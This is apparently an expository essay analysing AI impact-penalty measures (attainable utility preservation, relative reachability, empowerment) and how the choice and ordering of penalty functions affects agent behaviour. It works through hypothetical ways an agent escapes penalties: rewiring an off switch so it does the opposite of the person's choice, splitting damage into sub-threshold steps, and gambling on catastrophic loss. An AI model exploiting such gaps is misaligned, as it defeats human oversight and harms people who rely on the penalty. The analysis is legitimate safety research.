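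The sushi example shows netting in a measure that has no list of goals. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions can determine the future state, defined as the maximum mutual information between the two. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach within a given time. Suppose the agent can reach eight states, four of which contain a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. Its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it replaces the sushi with a vase, it can no longer reach those four states but can reach four new ones with a vase. Empowerment is still 3 bits because the number of reachable states is the same. Undiscounted relative reachability over the twelve states would give a penalty of 4/12, since it compares the states one by one before averaging.

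Krakovna and colleagues, whose original example did not include these numbers, say the agent would escape a penalty for destroying the vase. They presumably mean that the vase will break at the end of the belt. The loss of the sushi goes undetected for the same reason. They also doubt that rewarding empowerment directly would be better, because an agent rewarded this way would interfere with other people to keep its options open.

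Netting is reasonable for a designer who cares only about the expected change and has no idea which goal is the true one. It is harder to defend when each goal represents a particular person's need.

### Rare disasters

Even a penalty that applies f to each goal separately has already averaged over chance, because attainable value is an expectation. An action with a 1 per cent chance of destroying a goal worth 10 lowers that goal's attainable value to 9.9. The difference is 0.1, the same as for a certain loss of 0.1. Naiff and Goel remark that the list of baseline values in AUP is not random, because its entries are optimal expected values. The distance between this list and the list for the agent's action therefore does not depend on which outcomes and probabilities produced the expected values.

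In the running example, an action with a 9 per cent chance of destroying all ten goals has an expected loss of 0.9 per goal, for a total penalty of 9. Action B, which delays every goal by one step, has a penalty of 10. An agent choosing between the two would therefore risk destroying all ten goals to avoid a one-step delay. With γ = 0.996, each goal is worth 250 and a one-step delay lowers that value by 1, so the agent would accept any chance of total destruction below 0.4 per cent to avoid the delay.

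Switching to a harsher f doesn't help if the agent applies it after averaging:

| Function | Certain loss of 0.1 | 1% chance of losing 10, averaging first | 1% chance of losing 10, applying f first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated or absolute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Squared | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Amount above a threshold of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The middle columns are identical because the input to f is 0.1 in both cases. The designer can penalise the gamble more than the small loss only by applying a curved function to each outcome. The first row doesn't change because both standard functions are linear for losses, so the order affects their penalties only if an action might cause either a gain or a loss. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 has a penalty of 0 if the agent averages first. If it applies f first, the penalty is 10 with absolute differences and 5 with truncated ones.

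Thresholds are especially risky here. If the agent takes the 1 per cent gamble a hundred times, the goal has a 63 per cent chance of being gone. A linear penalty adds up to about 6.3, which matches the expected loss, but a threshold of 1 on the averaged differences never produces a penalty.

The problem can also affect the off switch. *Towards a New Impact Measure* places the expectations inside the absolute value bars, and describes the result as an agent that preserves people's ability to switch it off when they want to. That is true when the agent is deciding whether to disable the switch. But suppose a person is equally likely to press the button or leave it alone, and the agent rewires the button so that pressing it keeps the agent on and leaving it alone turns the agent off. The agent's chance of staying on is 50 per cent before and after. Every attainable value is unchanged, so the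 penalty is 0, although the agent now does the opposite of what the person chose. The post doesn't discuss this case. The differences cancel completely only if the chance of a press is 50 per cent, and the agent would need a reason to rewire the button, such as a task that gives more reward when people want to stop it.

Comparing the two worlds outcome by outcome would detect the rewiring, but the agent must decide which outcomes to pair. If it pairs the case where the person presses the button in one world with the same case in the other, it measures the full change in each goal's value. If it draws the outcomes independently, it would be penalized even for doing nothing. For example, a goal that ends up worth 10 or 0 with equal probability will differ between two independent draws half of the time, so the average absolute penalty would be 5. The remedy from the future-tasks paper, using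 identical random events in both runs, would solve this in a simulator.

An expectation also depends on the agent's estimate of the probabilities. If the agent mistakes a 1 per cent risk for a 0.01 per cent risk, the value difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists inaccurate models as an open question, and Turner guesses there that they are unlikely to lead to large impacts, provided that people don't start the agent near the means of causing one. This seems more plausible for an agent in a warehouse than for one with access to the internet.

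### Why errors don't cancel

Estimation errors pull in the other direction. Suppose a harmless action has no real effect on a goal, but the agent's estimate of the value difference contains an error ε that is zero on average. Over many estimates, the errors cancel. Their absolute values don't, because each one is positive or zero. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average absolute difference is about 0.80σ. The average truncated difference is exactly half of that, about 0.40σ, because

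max(ε, 0) = (|ε| + ε)/2

and the second term averages to zero. Each f therefore has a noise floor, a positive penalty for actions that change nothing, apart from inaction itself.

The floor distorts small differences far more than large ones:

| Real effect on the goal | Average truncated penalty | Average absolute penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain of 3σ | 0.00σ | 3.00σ |
| Gain of σ | 0.08σ | 1.17σ |
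| No change | 0.40σ | 0.80σ |
| Loss of σ | 1.08σ | 1.17σ |
| Loss of 3σ | 3.00σ | 3.00σ |

With absolute differences, a real loss of σ raises the penalty only 0.37σ above that of a harmless action. Truncated differences separate the two better, but although they are meant to ignore gains, a gain of σ lowers the penalty in the table from 0.40σ to 0.08σ. Among actions that do no harm, a noisy loss-only penalty is therefore lower for those that make the agent more able to achieve the auxiliary goals. The effect can't exceed 0.40σ per goal, and no such action has a lower penalty than doing nothing, but it pushes the agent towards the gains in power that absolute differences are meant to discourage.

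The floor can also make an agent less careful, because it penalises harmless moves. With perfect estimates, an agent with Turner's gridworld settings would accept a detour of up to 17 steps to spare one of 30 goals. If the errors in the differences have a standard deviation of 1 per cent of each goal's baseline value, every extra move adds a penalty of about 0.67 × 0.008 ≈ 0.005, on top of the 0.0013 lost to the delay. The longest acceptable detour then falls to about three steps, so the agent would do more damage.

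A designer can lower the floor by averaging before applying f. Averaging 100 independent estimates of a value difference lowers it by a factor of ten. Netting across goals has the same effect. With 1,000 goals and independent errors, the average of the absolute errors is 0.80σ, but the absolute value of the average error is about 0.025σ. A possible compromise is to net within small groups of goals that represent much the same thing, such as different ways of using one vase, and apply f to each group's average. The designer would then have to judge which goals are interchangeable.

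The agent may not know whether an outlying estimate is an error or a sign of real danger. Suppose it uses five neural networks to estimate the loss from an action, and four give 0 while the fifth gives 10. The agent should average before applying f if the fifth network is wrong, but apply f first if that network has detected a real danger that the others missed. With a squared penalty, averaging first gives 2² = 4, and applying f first gives 100/5 = 20. The spread of the estimates is the same whether the fifth network is right or wrong, so the agent needs other information to choose, such as how often each network has been right before.

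Some of the noise comes from predictions about people. *Towards a New Impact Measure* notes that almost any action slightly shifts the estimated chance of a later shutdown, if only because the agent's model is uncertain. Dividing by the impact of a small reference act, such as making one paperclip, doesn't remove this noise, because the proposal calculates that unit from the act's immediate effects and the noise arises in the long-term penalty. Turner listed the noise as a possible flaw in the proposal.

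### Temporary losses and later gains

Time raises a similar problem when the penalty looks ahead. The weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues use to catch delayed effects runs over the states that follow if the agent stays idle, a sequence they call an inaction rollout:

RV(s₀) = (1 − γ) · ( V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + … )

Here s₀ is the state at the start of the rollout, s₁ the state one idle step later, and so on. They calculate this rollout value for the current state and the baseline state, subtract one from the other, and only then apply f, so a loss at one moment can cancel a gain at another.

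Suppose the agent sends a machine away for an upgrade. A goal that depends on the machine earns 1 per step, so with γ = 0.9 its baseline value is 10. The machine comes back after five steps and then earns 1.129 per step, which raises the value to 11.29. Until then the agent can only wait, so the goal's attainable value is lower the longer the wait:

| Idle steps after sending the machine away | Attainable value | Value difference |
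| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 7.41 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 8.23 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 9.14 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 10.16 | −0.16 |
| 5 or more | 11.29 | −1.29 |

The weighted average of the attainable values is 10, the same as the baseline, so the truncated and absolute penalties are both 0. If the agent applied f at each moment and averaged afterwards, the truncated penalty would be 0.77 and the absolute penalty 1.54. These numbers are illustrative, not results from the paper.

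The cancellation matters if someone needs the machine during the first four steps, as with a hospital ventilator, because the gain comes too late. If nobody needs it then, the upgrade is harmless. In 2018, Turner suggested taking the larger of an immediate and a delayed penalty. This avoids the problem in this case because it applies f before combining the two moments, and the immediate penalty is 3.33 under either f.

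Krakovna and colleagues use the other order for unreachability, which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state. They compare the two rollouts moment by moment and then average the results, none of which can be negative, so nothing cancels. They don't explain why the order differs, but one advantage of averaging values first is that it takes less computation. In a deterministic world with 1,000 states, the agent needs one rollout value per state for each goal, while a moment-by-moment comparison depends on up to a million pairs of states.

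### Splitting a loss into small steps

Because penalties under the stepwise inaction baseline add up from one action to the next, it can matter whether an agent causes a loss all at once or bit by bit. Suppose it drains a reservoir on which one goal depends, either by opening a gate or with 100 strokes of a pump, and the goal loses 10 in total. Leaving out discounting, the total penalties are:

| Function | 10 at once | 100 losses of 0.1 |
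| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated or absolute | 10 | 10 |
| Squared | 100 | 1 |
| Amount above a threshold of 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Square root | 3.2 | 31.6 |

The total penalty for a given loss is independent of the number of steps only if the penalty is linear. If the function penalises large losses disproportionately, spreading the same damage over more steps lowers the total penalty; with a square root, it raises the total. With a threshold, the agent can empty the reservoir without any penalty by keeping the loss at each step below the threshold. This is a serious drawback of the sum of squares and the threshold, which otherwise did well at separating a catastrophe from acceptable work.

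A p-norm avoids the drawback because it takes the root of the summed powers. If only one goal changes, the p-norm equals the size of that change, so 100 losses of 0.1 still add up to 10. If several goals change, the penalties for separate steps add up to at least the penalty for doing everything at once. At p = 2, destroying ten goals worth 10 each has a penalty of about 31.6 if the agent does it in one step, and 100 if it destroys them one by one. The agent therefore can't reduce the penalty by going slowly, but the gap between the penalties for large and small losses is somewhat smaller.

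Measuring the accumulated difference, as the inaction baseline does, also prevents splitting. After the hundredth stroke of the pump, the goal is 10 below the baseline, and a squared penalty is 100 no matter how gradually the agent got there. But that baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo desirable results, such as the rescue of a vase.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* discusses splitting under "action granularity", meaning how finely the designer divides behaviour into actions. The proposal compares each stage of a plan with the stage before. Suppose the plan is to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The agent first compares opening the door and then waiting with doing nothing. It next compares opening the door, walking and then waiting with opening the door and then waiting. Finally, it isolates sitting down by comparing the full plan with opening the door, walking and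 then waiting. The penalty for the plan is the sum of the three penalties.

Dividing the plan more finely can't lower this total. If a goal's value goes from V₀ to V₁ and then to V₂, the triangle inequality gives

|V₀ − V₂| ≤ |V₀ − V₁| + |V₁ − V₂|

The penalty from a single comparison across both steps is therefore no larger than the total from two separate comparisons. The reference act stays a single action however finely the plan is divided, so splitting the plan can't lower the penalty in units of that act either. Truncated differences have the same property, although the post doesn't discuss them. Squared differences and thresholds lack it, which is why the table shows a lower penalty for splitting.

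However, the penalty can rise without any additional effect on the world, for example because of the noise floor. If an agent makes a harmless movement in one action, estimation errors add about 0.80σ to its absolute penalty for each goal. If the designer divides the movement into 100 actions, each with fresh errors, the errors add about 80σ. An agent with finer motor control would then receive a larger penalty for the same movement.

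An agent that makes a new plan at every step could also ignore the penalties from its earlier actions. Turner imagines a button that adds 0.1 to the penalty each time the agent presses it and offers an expected 0.5 of task reward. No single plan would include more than five presses, but if the reward keeps failing to arrive, the agent could keep making the same plan and pressing the button. He therefore adds all past penalties to any plan that involves further action and leaves them out of a plan to do nothing. The agent stops once the accumulated penalties outweigh what it can still expect to gain. This total resets to zero after a long period, which he suggests should be 100 years.

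### The cost of undoing a change

If a goal loses 10 and later recovers fully, the stepwise penalties add up to 10 with truncated differences and 20 with absolute differences, which count the recovery as a second change of the same size.

A full loss followed by a full recovery happens less often than it might seem, because attainable value already accounts for repairs. If the agent can restore a goal worth 10 in one step, an immediate comparison with γ = 0.9 shows a loss of only 1. The full loss and recovery can occur when the values are measured after an assumed period of inaction.

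The front door left open to the wind is such a case. If the vase inside is worth 10, opening the door incurs a penalty of 10 before anything breaks, because an idle agent would leave it open. When the agent closes the door behind it, the predicted value rises from 0 back to 10.

| What the agent does | Truncated | Absolute | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the door and leaves it open | 10 | 10 | the vase breaks |
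| Opens the door and closes it again | 10 | 20 | the vase stays intact |

With truncated differences, the agent has no reason to close the door, and with absolute differences, closing it doubles the penalty, which gives the agent a reason to leave it open.

The same arithmetic applies to any plan in a world that changes only through the agent's actions. For each goal, the total gain along the way equals the total loss minus the net loss at the end, so

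total absolute penalty = 2 × total loss − net loss

For permanent damage with no gains, the net loss equals the total loss, and the two functions agree. If everything returns to where it started, the net loss is 0 and the absolute penalty is twice the truncated one. Halving λ would correct the penalty for temporary changes but also halve it for permanent damage.

Comparing only the beginning and end of a plan would remove the penalty for a round trip. Some people had suggested to Turner that a penalty shouldn't depend on how finely one divides a plan, and a whole-plan comparison comes closer to that. *Towards a New Impact Measure* rejects this comparison because it isn't dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent may judge the same plan differently once it is under way. At the start, opening and closing the door has no net effect. But if the agent reconsiders after opening the door and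 compares from that point, closing the door changes the vase's value by 10. The agent might then leave the door open, even though the plan was harmless only because it included closing it.

Safety is also a reason to penalise the first half by itself, because people may switch the agent off between the two halves, leaving only the damage. Turner wanted a penalty that discourages plans that would have a large impact if somebody interrupted them. He acknowledged that this makes some plans awkward to carry out because they begin with a large effect, even though their overall effect is small. He left open whether a different formula could allow such plans and still protect against interruption.

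Turner's proposed safeguard against manipulating the penalty could make tidying up even harder. To stop an agent from taking odd steps just to reduce its measured impact, he suggested a prohibitive penalty on any action that doesn't immediately improve its prospects for the task compared with doing nothing. This could penalize an agent sent to buy milk for closing the door behind it, since that doesn't bring it any closer to the shop. Turner conceded that the test might be too strict, but he preferred that to one that was too lenient.
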